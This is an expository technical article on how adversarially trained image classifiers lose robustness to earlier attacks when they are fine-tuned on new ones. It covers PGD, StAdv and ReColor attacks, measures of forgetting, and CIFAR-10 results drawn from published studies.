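# Loss of earlier adversarial robustness when a model is trained on new attacks

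## Adversarial training and the arrival of new attacks

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine-learning model to keep giving correct answers when someone alters its inputs to make it fail. Developers usually obtain it through adversarial training, in which they attack the model while it trains and teach it the right answers for the altered inputs. The protection holds best against the kind of alteration used in training, and researchers keep publishing new kinds. Training the model further on a new attack often removes some of its protection against earlier ones, a loss researchers call forgetting. Most work on forgetting concerns image classifiers, networks that assign a picture to one class from a fixed list.

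### Adversarial examples, threat models and budgets

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a model gets it wrong. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) explained why small changes can be enough. A linear model scores an input by a weighted sum of its n values. If an attacker shifts every value by a tiny amount ε, upward where the weight is positive and downward where it is negative, the score rises by εmn, where m is the average size of a weight. The effect therefore grows with the number of values. Images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small color photographs in ten classes, have 32 by 32 pixels with three color values each, or 3,072 values. With ε at 8/255, the score can move by about 96 times the average size of a weight. Deep networks are not linear, but the paper argued that they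 behave linearly enough for the same attack to work.

A threat model states what the attacker may change, by how much, and what the attacker knows about the model. In the most common kind, the attacker adds a perturbation δ to the input, and the size of δ may not exceed a perturbation budget ε. The ℓ∞ norm measures the size of δ as the largest change to any single value, while the ℓ2 norm measures it as Euclidean distance, which allows large changes to a few values if the others change little.

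The usual ℓ∞ budget on CIFAR-10 is 8/255. Image files store each color value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so an attacker can change each value by at most 8. If a pixel has red 120, green 200 and blue 3, the attacker can choose any red from 112 to 128 and any green from 192 to 208. Blue can only range from 0 to 11 because the result must be a valid image. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) notes that attacks enforce this by clipping. The attacker can change each of the other 1,023 pixels independently within the same limits.

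A white-box attacker knows the model's weights and can compute gradients through it. A black-box attacker can at most send the model inputs and see its outputs, or craft examples on a substitute model and hope that they also fool the target.

### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put adversarial training into the form that most later work uses. Let θ be the weights, L the training loss, (x, y) an input and its label drawn from the data distribution D, and S the set of perturbations that the threat model allows. The goal is

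$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

The inner maximization is the attacker's job: find the allowed perturbation that hurts most. The outer minimization is the defender's: choose weights for which even that perturbation does little harm. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so Mądry and colleagues approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats the update

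$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y))\big).$$

α is the step size, and Π moves the image back to the nearest allowed image. With their CIFAR-10 settings (a budget of 8 and seven attack steps of size 2), one training step runs as follows.

1. Draw a batch of images with their labels, and start each image from a random point within 8 units of the original.
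2. Hold the weights fixed and compute how the loss changes with each pixel value.
3. Move every value by 2 in the direction that raises the loss. Pull back any value that has strayed more than 8 from the original or left the 0–255 range.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the image has made seven moves. These could carry a value 14 units, so the pulling back does real work.
5. Feed the finished images to the network with their original, correct labels, compute the gradient with respect to the weights, and update the weights as in ordinary training.

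The attack on the next batch uses the updated weights. Each step needs eight gradient computations, compared with one in ordinary training, which is much of the reason developers are reluctant to retrain robust models.

It isn't obvious that step 5 improves the min-max objective, because the perturbation depends on the weights. For smooth functions, Danskin's theorem shows that the gradient at the worst-case input gives a descent direction for this objective. Its assumptions don't hold in practice, because real networks contain functions with kinks and PGD finds only an approximate maximum. Mądry and colleagues relied instead on the observation that the adversarial loss fell steadily in their runs.

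Their CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly (its clean accuracy) and 45.8% of images under a 20-step PGD attack (its robust accuracy against that attack). With ordinary training, their wide network classified 95.2% of unaltered images correctly. An undefended network typically has almost no robust accuracy at this budget. Laidlaw and Feizi, whose color attack is described below, measured 0.0% for theirs.

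### The attacks that recur in this literature

Several attacks use the same additive threat model but search it differently. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow and colleagues, takes one step of size ε along the sign of the gradient. PGD takes many smaller steps, so it usually finds more damaging perturbations.

The CW attacks, named after Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, come from *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016). They look for the smallest perturbation that changes the network's answer. *Feature Squeezing* (2017) explains that their objective uses the logits, the raw class scores before the network converts them to probabilities, which makes the optimization easier. In robustness tables, "CW" can mean something slightly different. Mądry and colleagues, for example, kept the CW loss but optimized it with PGD within a fixed perturbation budget.

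*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) introduces an attack that changes randomly placed square patches of an image, using only the model's output scores to guide the search. Because the attack needs no gradients, it still works on a model whose gradients are misleading, a condition known as gradient masking that can make a weak defense look strong.

*Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) introduced AutoAttack, which combines Square Attack, FAB, and two versions of PGD that set their own step sizes. An image counts as robust only if it survives all four attacks. Evaluators have no settings to tune, so they are less likely to run a weak test by accident.

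The remaining two attacks allow different kinds of changes to the image. StAdv, introduced in *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples* (Xiao, Zhu et al., 2018), moves pixels small distances without changing their colors. It adds a penalty when neighboring pixels move differently, so that the picture bends smoothly. ReColor (short for ReColorAdv), introduced in *Functional Adversarial Attacks* (Laidlaw and Feizi, 2019), applies one function to every color in the image, so all pixels of a given red must become the same new red. Because such uniform changes are hard to notice, Laidlaw and Feizi could let each color value change by about 25/255 when working in RGB, roughly three times the usual ℓ∞ budget.

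### Why robustness to one attack need not carry to another

The min-max objective covers only perturbations in S, so a network may reach a low loss on all of them and still fail on a change that a person would consider smaller. The standard example is shifting an image sideways by one pixel. The picture looks the same to a viewer, but where a black pixel sat next to a white one, a value changes by 255, about 32 times the ℓ∞ budget. Training within that budget never includes such an image.

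Xiao and colleagues tested attacks on a small CIFAR-10 network trained against PGD. FGSM fooled it on 22.8% of attempts, CW on 21.4%, and StAdv on 49.2%. People had trouble seeing StAdv's alterations. When asked whether the original image or the StAdv version looked more realistic, participants chose the StAdv version 47% of the time, close to chance.

Laidlaw and Feizi trained a separate copy of one network against each attack, then tested every copy against all the attacks. The figures below are the percentages of CIFAR-10 test images that each copy still classified correctly.

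| Training | Unaltered images | ReColor | ℓ∞ at 8/255 | StAdv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 92.2 | 3.0 | 0.0 | 0.9 |
| Against ReColor | 88.7 | 45.8 | 5.7 | 3.6 |
| Against ℓ∞ | 84.8 | 50.6 | 30.6 | 16.0 |
| Against StAdv | 82.7 | 8.0 | 0.5 | 26.2 |

The network trained against StAdv had almost no protection against ordinary ℓ∞ perturbations. Robustness to one attack sometimes carries over to another, but not equally in both directions. Training on ℓ∞ perturbations protected better against ReColor than training on ReColor did, yet training on ReColor gave little protection against ℓ∞. Laidlaw and Feizi think the likely reason for the carry-over is that ℓ∞ and ReColor attacks both change pixel values in place, whereas StAdv moves content from one pixel to another. These results come from one fairly small network and depend on the budgets chosen. A distance in pixel values can't be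 converted into an amount of bending, so one cannot say that two such attacks are equally strong.

Protection against two attacks separately does not guarantee protection against both at once. Consider two neighboring gray pixels, each with brightness 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. One threat model allows any pixel to change by up to 0.03, and a second allows the whole image to darken uniformly by up to 10%. An attacker who darkens the image by 10% and then lightens the first pixel by 0.03 ends with 0.48 and 0.45. Neither threat model allows this result, because the second pixel changed by 0.05 and uniform darkening would have kept the two pixels equal. Laidlaw and Feizi prove the general version. When they combined ReColor, StAdv and ℓ∞ perturbations, a network trained on that combination kept only 3.6% robust accuracy.

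The method used to search for adversarial examples can matter even when the perturbation budget stays the same. Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained on FGSM examples at a large budget overfitted to those one-step examples and showed no robustness to PGD.

### A new attack meets a deployed model

*Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (Dai, Cianfarani et al., 2025) describes a situation in which an organization trains a model against the attacks it knows, such as ℓp perturbations, and deploys it. Later, a research group publishes a spatial attack that defeats the model. Attackers can use the published method until the organization ships an update.

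Dai and colleagues let K(t) be the set of attacks that the defender knows at time t, and judge the model by its average loss when each input is subjected to whichever attack in K(t) produces the highest loss. They allow a higher loss during a grace period after a new attack appears, after which the model must meet the stricter limit again. A defense that resists the new attack but no longer resists an old one fails this standard, because the old attack remains in K(t).

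The organization could retrain from scratch on everything in K(t), which takes a lot of computation and prolongs the exposure. It could also leave the model alone and hope that the original training generalizes, though Dai and colleagues point out that methods built for unforeseen attacks do not reach high robustness across attacks. Or it could fine-tune the model by briefly continuing training from the existing weights. In their experiments, initial training takes 100 passes over the data and fine-tuning takes 10. Fine-tuning on the newest attack alone requires the least computation but carries the greatest risk of forgetting.

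### Catastrophic forgetting

Neural networks also forget in this way outside security. *Maintaining Adversarial Robustness in Continuous Learning* (Ru, Cao and colleagues, 2024) describes catastrophic forgetting as the dramatic drop in performance on earlier tasks that typically occurs when a network trains on new ones without access to the earlier data. This happens because all tasks share the same weights, and the gradient that updates them comes only from the current data. Training therefore changes weights that mattered for an earlier task if doing so helps with the new one.

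Preventing this loss of robustness entirely would also prevent learning. If a layer multiplies the earlier inputs X by a weight matrix W, an update ΔW leaves its outputs on those inputs unchanged only if XΔW = 0. When the earlier inputs vary in every possible direction, the only such update is zero, so the layer can learn nothing more. Researchers call the two goals stability (keeping what the network could do) and plasticity (being able to learn something else), and every method for updating a defended model gives up some of one to get the other.

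Research on continual learning, which studies networks trained on a succession of tasks, distinguishes three settings. In task-incremental learning, each new task adds classes, and the model receives the task's identity at test time. Class-incremental learning also adds classes, but the model doesn't receive the task's identity. In domain-incremental learning, the labels stay the same and the inputs change, as when a road-sign classifier first receives photographs taken in snow. Zhou and Hua (2024), in *Defense without Forgetting*, argue that a sequence of attacks most resembles domain-incremental learning. An image of a cat keeps its label after an FGSM or PGD attack, and a single output layer handles both clean and attacked images.

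The analogy is limited because an adversarial example is made for a particular network, while snow looks the same whatever the classifier's weights are. When Mądry and colleagues attacked their CIFAR-10 model with seven-step PGD computed on the model itself, it classified 50.0% of images correctly. Its accuracy was 64.2% on examples computed on an independently trained copy, and 86.0%, just below clean accuracy, on examples from a copy trained only on unaltered images. An update changes the weights, and a white-box attacker will then rerun the old attack against the new ones, so the earlier "domain" shifts along with the model.

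### Changing attacks and changing tasks

A second line of research has nearly the same name but concerns robustness as new tasks or classes arrive, rather than new attacks. Ru and colleagues train a network on a sequence of classification tasks, such as successive portions of the CIFAR-100 image collection, and try to preserve its robustness on earlier tasks by projecting weight updates away from directions that matter for the earlier data. In *Adversarial Robust Memory-Based Continual Learner*, Mi, Tang and colleagues introduce classes in groups while keeping PGD as the attack, and they explicitly distinguish their problem from adapting to new attacks.

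Results on learning new classes don't transfer directly to learning new attacks. Mi and colleagues stored 200 earlier CIFAR-10 images to train on again as new classes arrived. Adding adversarial training to this procedure cut final accuracy on unaltered images from 48.8% to 28.2% and raised accuracy under PGD from 0.3% to 17.9%. They attribute the extra forgetting to attacks on images from the current classes, which raise the network's probabilities for earlier classes. Training then pushes those probabilities down harder than it would with unaltered images. When only the attack changes, training includes images of every class at every stage, and these counteract that push.

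## Measuring how much earlier robustness an update costs

Measuring how much earlier robustness a model has lost requires comparing its robustness before and after an update. A developer therefore has to keep every attack the model was supposed to resist and rerun all of them after each training stage.

### The accuracy matrix

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, proposed a way of recording such results for networks that learn one task after another, and it carries over to attacks almost unchanged. Suppose the defender learns of attacks 1 to T in that order, and count the initial training as stage 1. Let $h_k$ be the model at the end of stage k, and let $A_j(x, y, h)$ be the altered image that attack j produces when someone aims it at model h. After each stage the developer tests $h_k$ under every attack on the same n test images and records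 the robust accuracy

$$R_{k,j}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[h_k(A_j(x_i,y_i,h_k))=y_i\big],$$

where the bracket contributes 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Each row describes one model, and each column follows the robustness to one attack from stage to stage. The diagonal entry $R_{k,k}$ is the accuracy on an attack just after the model has trained on it. Entries to the left of the diagonal concern earlier attacks. Entries to the right concern attacks that the defender had not yet heard of, and the developer can fill them in later from a saved copy of the old model.

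Each attack needs the same budget and the same number of search steps at every stage. Otherwise, differences within a column may reflect changes in the test as well as changes in the model. The developer should also save the result for each image, because percentages alone are not enough to compute union accuracy.

The simplest summary is the average accuracy after the last stage,

$$\mathrm{ACC}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T}R_{T,j}.$$

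It gives no hint of what the model could do earlier. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato therefore add backward transfer, which compares the final accuracy on each earlier attack with the diagonal:

$$\mathrm{BWT}=\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{j=1}^{T-1}\big(R_{T,j}-R_{j,j}\big).$$

A negative value means that later training did harm. Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018), in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*, objected that the diagonal ignores whatever happened in between. Their forgetting measure starts from the best accuracy at any earlier stage. For attack j after stage k, with j < k, it is

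$$f_j^k=\max_{l<k}R_{l,j}-R_{k,j},$$

and the average forgetting is the mean of this quantity over the k − 1 earlier attacks. A negative value means that robustness to the attack is higher than it has ever been.

The two measures differ when robustness to an attack improves after the stage that trained on it. This happened when Dai and colleagues fine-tuned a network on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Accuracy under StAdv was 68.31% just after the update for StAdv, rose to 73.10% after an update for ℓ∞ perturbations, and fell to 54.73% after one for ReColor. The loss is 13.58 points measured from the diagonal and 18.37 points measured from the best earlier stage. The second number is more useful here because the last update replaced the model with 73.10% accuracy.

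### A worked example on CIFAR-10

Dai and colleagues also trained CIFAR-10 models on ℓ2, StAdv, ℓ∞ and ReColor attacks, in that order. The ℓ2 budget was 0.5 and the ℓ∞ budget was the usual 8/255. The limits for StAdv and ReColor came from the papers that introduced those attacks. In the "FT Single" runs, each update continues training on only the newest attack (naive fine-tuning). The figures below are percentages of test images that the model classified correctly. The last two columns cover only the attacks that the defender knew at that stage.

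| Training so far | Unaltered | ℓ2 | StAdv | ℓ∞ | ReColor | Average, known | Union, known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | 91.17 | 69.70 | 2.08 | 28.41 | 44.94 | 69.70 | 69.70 |
| then StAdv | 80.89 | 45.45 | 54.50 | 6.09 | 41.98 | 49.98 | 41.05 |
| then ℓ∞ | 87.99 | 70.53 | 11.17 | 41.63 | 63.46 | 41.11 | 7.95 |
| then ReColor | 90.41 | 66.47 | 3.93 | 29.60 | 69.03 | 42.26 | 2.49 |

After the last update, forgetting is 70.53 − 66.47 = 4.06 points on ℓ2, 54.50 − 3.93 = 50.57 on StAdv, and 41.63 − 29.60 = 12.03 on ℓ∞. The mean is 22.22 points, which is not close to the value for any of the three attacks.

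Union accuracy counts an image only if the model classifies it correctly under every known attack:

$$U_k=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min_{j\le k}\mathbf{1}\big[h_k(A_j(x_i,y_i,h_k))=y_i\big].$$

Union accuracy cannot exceed the lowest entry in the row. How far it falls below that entry depends on whether the attacks fool the model on the same images. A model with 50% accuracy under each of two attacks has a union accuracy of 50% if it classifies the same images correctly under both, and 0% if it classifies no image correctly under both. In the table, the final model classifies 3.93% of images correctly under StAdv, or 393 of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images. It misclassifies 144 of those under at least one of the other three attacks, which leaves a union accuracy of 2.49%.

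The loss of robustness to StAdv barely shows in the average accuracy of 42.26%. That average rose from 41.11% at the last update because it now included ReColor, at 69.03%. Accuracy on unaltered images and on the newest attack also improved. Over the same update, union accuracy across all four attacks fell from 7.74% to 2.49%. An attacker who can choose the method will choose StAdv, and against that attacker the final model is about as weak as the one never trained on StAdv.

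Accuracy on ℓ2 attacks followed a different pattern. It dropped by 24.25 points with the StAdv update and then returned to 70.53% with the ℓ∞ update, although training had used no ℓ2 examples since the first stage. ℓ2 and ℓ∞ perturbations both make small changes to pixel values in place, so the model plausibly relearned the protection from the ℓ∞ examples. The weights may also have kept some of it in a form that the StAdv update had disabled. The matrix isn't enough to distinguish these explanations. The published table also doesn't report the spread across training runs, so the 0.83-point gain over the starting value may well be noise.

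Measuring forgetting only at the end of a sequence also misses losses that later recover. The final figure for ℓ2 is only 4.06 points, but anyone who deployed the second model ran a system with 45.45% ℓ2 accuracy until the next update, and attackers who still had the old method could use it during that time.

Two details of the tests affect how far to trust the table. Dai and colleagues used the full AutoAttack ensemble for ℓ2 and ℓ∞ but a 20-step search for StAdv and ReColor, so a stronger search might lower the numbers in the last two columns. They also kept the epoch from each run that had the best results on known attacks, so a developer who keeps the last epoch could see a larger loss of robustness.

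### Joint training as the reference

A drop in a column can have different causes. Fine-tuning may have overwritten robustness that the network could have kept. The attacks may also conflict, so that any network that resists one must give up some resistance to another, or the network may be too small to resist them all. A better update procedure helps only in the first case, but the matrix looks the same in all three.

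Joint training helps to tell these cases apart. The developer trains a fresh copy of the network on all the known attacks at once and tests it in the same way. Of the joint recipes that Dai and colleagues tried on the four CIFAR-10 attacks, the one with the highest union accuracy (37.44%) trains on whichever attack does the most damage to each image. That model reached 52.30% on StAdv, so conflict or limited capacity can explain at most 2.20 of the 50.57 points that naive fine-tuning lost there, and the other 48.37 were avoidable.

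On ℓ2 the comparison is reversed. The jointly trained model reached only 57.62%, 8.85 points below the naively updated one. An update procedure that matched joint training exactly would have forgotten 12.91 points on ℓ2, about three times the naive figure, even though the resulting model would be far safer against an attacker who can choose among methods. Forgetting on one attack can therefore result from a sensible compromise between attacks.

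A poorly trained reference model can make forgetting look like a tradeoff between attacks. Dai and colleagues conclude that forgetting is "independent from tradeoffs between attacks", based on a second sequence that starts with ℓ∞. Fine-tuning on StAdv cut ℓ∞ accuracy from 51.44% to 31.14%, while they write that training from scratch and replay could all keep at least 40%. But in their table, joint training that minimizes the average loss over the two attacks reached only 30.05%, slightly below naive fine-tuning. The two other joint recipes reached 44.96% and 40.86%, which is enough to support the conclusion, since one good model shows that the robustness was attainable. A developer who had tried only the averaging recipe would have wrongly blamed a conflict between the attacks, so it is safer to try several recipes and use the best result as the reference.

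Joint training with the same architecture cannot show whether the attacks conflict or the network lacks capacity. To find out, the developer also has to train a larger network jointly. If the larger network does better on all the attacks together, the original lacked capacity. Difficulty also varies with the data. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the best joint recipe reached a union accuracy of only 18.74% on the same four attacks, so an updated model's union accuracy there can be low but still close to the best the network can reach.

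Chaudhry and colleagues also use the jointly trained reference model to measure intransigence, a model's inability to learn what is new. Intransigence is the jointly trained model's accuracy on the newest attack minus the updated model's accuracy on it. It should be measured alongside forgetting, because a developer can bring forgetting to zero by never updating the model. Without updates, the ℓ2-trained CIFAR-10 model would have forgotten nothing, but its accuracy against StAdv would still be 2.08%. Naive fine-tuning forgets more but has low intransigence. On ReColor, its intransigence is 65.10 − 69.03 = −3.93, meaning that it learned the newest attack slightly better than joint training did. Chaudhry and colleagues suggest that when methods that forget less also learn less, either the network's capacity is used up or the methods are using it badly.

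### Regenerating the attacks after each update

In the formula for $R_{k,j}$, the model $h_k$ is both the classifier and the target of the attack. If a developer instead tests $h_k$ on saved images that fooled an earlier model, the attack still targets that earlier model.

Testing an updated model only on stored adversarial examples can hide a remaining vulnerability. Suppose a classifier with two inputs, a and b, answers correctly when its score is positive, and the old version computes the score as 3a − b. On the input (0.5, 0.5) the score is 1.0. An attacker who may change each value by 0.3 can reach (0.2, 0.8), where the score is −0.2 and the answer is wrong. The developer stores this example. An update then swaps the roles of the two inputs, so the score becomes −a + 3b. The stored example now scores 2.2, so the vulnerability looks repaired. But an attacker who repeats the attack against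 the new weights moves to (0.8, 0.2), where the score is again −0.2, so the model is exactly as weak as before.

An ideal attack finds the most damaging input that the threat model allows. A stored example is one of the allowed inputs, so it cannot do more harm to the new model than the ideal attack. If accuracy on stored examples is wrong, it is therefore too high, and the forgetting computed from it is too low. Mądry and colleagues found a 14-point gap between examples from an independently trained copy and examples computed on the model itself, which gives a rough idea of the error's size. An updated model starts from the old weights, so stored examples may transfer to it better than that, but the developer cannot know how much better without running a fresh attack.

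Real attacks are approximate searches, so a stored example will occasionally fool the new model when a fresh attack on the same input finds nothing. These cases should count as failures of the model. If they are common, the fresh attack is probably working badly, perhaps because of gradient masking. Stored examples are therefore worth keeping as an extra test alongside the regenerated ones.

When an update changes the form of the defense, rerunning the old attack algorithm is only a minimum. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one built after the defense is final, with full knowledge of it, and adds that a modified defense needs an attack that accounts for the modification. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) warns that existing attacks with default settings may work poorly against a new defense because they were tuned on older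 ones. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues support this warning in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020). They broke thirteen published defenses whose developers had already attempted adaptive evaluations, and no single strategy worked against all thirteen.

Defenses that adapt while the model is in use can also appear more robust than they are. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (2022) examined nine such defenses, and its stronger evaluation cut the apparent robustness of four by more than half. Five of the nine were built on an already robust model, and none of the five improved on it. If an update only continues ordinary adversarial training on the same network, a strong standard attack is a reasonable first test. If it adds a detector, a filter or another module, the attack has to target the whole system, including the new part.

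### Continual adaptive robustness

The matrix records what happened, but a developer also needs a standard for deciding whether it was acceptable. The most explicit one comes from Dai, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, a position paper that preceded the experiments above. They define continual adaptive robustness as a game between a defender and an attacker in which both sides learn of new attacks over time. Let $K_{att}(t)$ be the set of threat models the attacker knows at time t and $K_{def}(t)$ the set the defender knows. Let L(h, K) be the error of model h over a set K. The defender wins if four conditions hold:

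1. The error on unaltered inputs never exceeds a tolerance $\delta_c$.
2. While the attacker knows a threat model that the defender doesn't, $L(h_t, K_{att}(t)) \le \delta_u$.
3. For a grace period Δt after a new threat model enters the defender's set, $L(h_t, K_{def}(t)) \le \delta_u$.
4. At all other times $L(h_t, K_{def}(t)) \le \delta_k$, where $\delta_k \le \delta_u$.

The looser tolerance $\delta_u$ applies to attacks the model has not trained on, and the stricter $\delta_k$ applies to those it should have learned to resist. The later version by Dai and colleagues, described in the previous section, drops the attacker's separate set and the condition on unaltered inputs.

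The position paper leaves the choice of L open, and that choice can determine whether a run passes. L equals 100% minus the average accuracy if it averages over attacks, and 100% minus the union accuracy if it takes the worst attack for each input. With an illustrative tolerance $\delta_k$ of 60%, the naive CIFAR-10 run passes after all four stages on average error (30.3%, 50.0%, 58.9% and 57.7%) but fails from the third stage on under worst-case error (30.3%, 59.0%, 92.1% and 97.5%). Dai and colleagues consider the worst case more realistic for security, along with a third option in which the attacker applies several alterations to the same image.

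The conditions for the waiting time are even harder to meet. When StAdv appeared in this sequence, the deployed model had 2.08% accuracy against it, so its worst-case error was at least 97.9% and it would have failed for any meaningful $\delta_u$. Similarly, in an earlier benchmark that the position paper cites, the best defense designed for unforeseen attacks had 3.30% accuracy on its worst attack. The updates took only 2.78, 1.57 and 3.11 hours on the hardware Dai and colleagues used. Naive fine-tuning could therefore meet a grace period of a few hours and still fail because the error remaining after the update is too high.

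These tolerances are absolute, so a model can meet them even after an update reduces its earlier robustness. After the StAdv update, the naive run meets the 60% limit even in the worst case, although it has just lost 24.25 points on ℓ2. A developer therefore needs the forgetting figures as well as the thresholds.

Continual adaptive robustness also assumes that the defender learns how a new attack works and can run it on the training data. The position paper describes a harder goal, adversarial resilience, in which the defender sees only the altered inputs that arrive during use, without their labels or originals. The defender then cannot regenerate the attack and can test only on static examples until someone works out the method behind them.

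The order of the attacks also affects the results. Dai and colleagues caution in the position paper that an update method may adapt more easily to one order than another, so comparing methods on a single arbitrary sequence can be unfair. In the later experiments, naive fine-tuning on the same four attacks in the order ℓ∞, StAdv, ReColor, ℓ2 ended with an average accuracy of 49.13% and a union accuracy of 15.78%, compared with 42.26% and 2.49% in the first order. Mean forgetting was 17.46 points instead of 22.22. Accuracy against StAdv again fell the most, by 37.82 points from its peak.

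## What happens when a model is trained on the new attack alone

Naive fine-tuning can remove almost all of a model's earlier robustness or almost none of it. In the CIFAR-10 run described above, it removed nearly all of the protection against StAdv but only about 4 points of the protection against ℓ2 attacks. The losses vary even more widely in experiments with other attacks and networks, and much of this variation comes from the order in which the model is trained on the attacks.

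### Sequences of clean, FGSM and PGD training

In 2024, Zhou and Hua presented their work as the first on the subject. They trained networks in two or three stages, each using unaltered images, FGSM examples or PGD examples, so "clean" training also counts as a task the model can forget. For MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, they used a small network with four convolutional and three fully connected layers. For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, they used two much larger wide residual networks. They limited ℓ∞ perturbations to 0.3 on MNIST, where pixel values run from 0 to 1, and used 40 PGD steps of 0.01. On the CIFAR datasets, they used the usual limit of 8/255 and ten steps of 2/255.

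The table gives the accuracy on the first task after both stages of naive training, with the jointly trained network's accuracy on that task in brackets.

| First stage, then second | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, then FGSM | 95.18 (99.11) | 70.60 (86.10) | 42.27 (56.44) |
| FGSM, then clean | 83.97 (98.52) | 34.90 (57.65) | 25.98 (35.88) |
| Clean, then PGD | 94.22 (99.35) | 71.09 (72.58) | 40.58 (46.01) |
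| PGD, then clean | 3.72 (95.44) | 15.19 (44.86) | 20.21 (22.54) |
| FGSM, then PGD | 96.48 (96.72) | 34.90 (49.81) | 24.08 (35.27) |
| PGD, then FGSM | 2.56 (94.29) | 17.14 (42.56) | 20.89 (21.45) |

The contrast is most extreme on MNIST. The network trained on PGD and then FGSM classified 2.56% of images correctly under PGD, compared with 94.29% for joint training. The network trained in the opposite order was only 0.24 points below joint training on FGSM. On CIFAR-10, the network trained on PGD and then FGSM had 17.14% accuracy under PGD, 25.42 points below joint training.

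Zhou and Hua conclude that going "from difficult to easy" causes more forgetting than going from easy to difficult. Their CIFAR-100 results don't support this, since PGD followed by FGSM left the network only 0.56 points below joint training, while the reverse order left it 11.19 points below. The CIFAR-100 network also kept 20.21% accuracy under PGD after a stage of clean training, and its accuracy on unaltered images reached only 47.47%. Ordinary training of a wide network on CIFAR-100 usually reaches about 80%, so the second stage may not have changed this network enough for it to forget much.

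These figures measure the shortfall from joint training at the end of each sequence. They don't measure forgetting, because the earlier peak accuracies are missing. Some entries also look unreliable. The CIFAR-10 network trained jointly on clean and FGSM images has an FGSM accuracy of 57.65% in one place and 47.65% in another, and 34.90 appears for two different sequences. The CIFAR-10 network trained on FGSM and then PGD has slightly lower accuracy under FGSM than under PGD (35.21%), although ten PGD steps should reduce accuracy at least as much as one FGSM step at the same budget. Its PGD accuracy is also 7.35 points below that of joint training, even though it had just trained on PGD. This suggests the network is weak in general, so its 14.91-point shortfall on FGSM is poor evidence of forgetting.

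In the row for clean and then PGD training, nearly all of the fall in clean accuracy is the usual loss that comes with robustness. A wide network with ordinary training classifies about 95% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, and Zhou and Hua's network classified only 71.09% correctly after PGD training. But joint training on clean and PGD images reached only 72.58%, so a better update procedure could not have recovered much of the loss.

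### Other attacks and budgets

Zhou and Hua, in *Supplementary Material for “Defense without Forgetting”*, extended the test to CW, AutoAttack and DDN, an ℓ2 attack that combines ideas from CW and PGD. Generating CW examples during training took too much computation, so they made the CW training and test sets in advance. They computed the AutoAttack and DDN examples on a separate network, a ResNet-18, and reused them. The naively trained model lost robustness to the earlier attack in every setting, and lost more when PGD came first.

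These sequences use static examples, and a network can learn to classify a fixed set of altered images without becoming hard to attack, much as it learns any other images. The AutoAttack results fit this reading. A CIFAR-10 network trained on PGD and then on AutoAttack examples transferred from another network reached 74.51% on those examples, compared with 34.71% for a PGD-trained network under AutoAttack in another test by the same researchers. Its PGD accuracy ended at 16.84%, little better than the 15.19% left when the second stage of training used clean images instead.

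Two pairs in the supplement involve new kinds of change to the image. In the table below, "patch" means an attack that replaces a small region of the image. All figures are for CIFAR-10, with joint training results again in brackets.

| Sequence | Accuracy on the first attack | Accuracy on the second attack |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM, then patch | 21.31 (43.83) | 59.55 (57.76) |
| Patch, then FGSM | 17.19 (57.76) | 58.31 (43.83) |
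| ℓ2 PGD, then ℓ∞ PGD | 64.41 (78.39) | 43.09 (44.84) |
| ℓ∞ PGD, then ℓ2 PGD | 21.88 (44.84) | 77.65 (78.39) |

When a network is trained on patches and FGSM one after the other, it loses robustness to the first attack in either order, as one would expect if the two attacks have little in common. With the two PGD attacks, the network loses more robustness when it is trained on ℓ2 last, but it still loses 14 points when it is trained on ℓ∞ last.

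Longer sequences don't necessarily do more harm. When Zhou and Hua trained a network on PGD, FGSM, patches, AutoAttack and clean images in turn, its PGD accuracy ended at 24.62%, higher than the 15.19% after the shorter sequence of PGD and clean images. The network fell furthest short of joint training on patches, where its accuracy was 34.23% compared with 61.24%. In the reverse order, the shortfall on patches was again the largest, at 21.20 points. This may be because patches differ most from the other attacks, but they came third in both orders, so it's unclear from these two runs whether their position mattered.

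Zhou and Hua trained a network on PGD with two budgets, stated as 8/255 and 80/255, and report severe forgetting when the strong attack comes first. Accuracy under the strong attack ended at 10.89%, compared with 36.57% for joint training. In the opposite order, accuracy under the weak attack ended at 36.59%, almost equal to the 37.03% for joint training. The experiment is hard to interpret because the larger budget is ten times the usual one for CIFAR-10 and lets an attacker change every color value by almost a third of its range.

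The text assigns a budget of 8/255 to the strong attack and 80/255 to the weak one, which is presumably a slip, but swapping them doesn't make the results consistent. Every image within 8/255 of the original is also within 80/255, so a good search with the larger budget can't leave more images correctly classified. After training on the weak attack and then the strong one, the network classified 36.59% of images correctly under the weak attack and 39.35% under the strong one. After training in the opposite order, it classified 42.56% correctly under the weak attack and 10.89% under the strong one. With a good search, the first result is impossible if the strong attack has the larger budget, and the second is impossible if the weak attack does.

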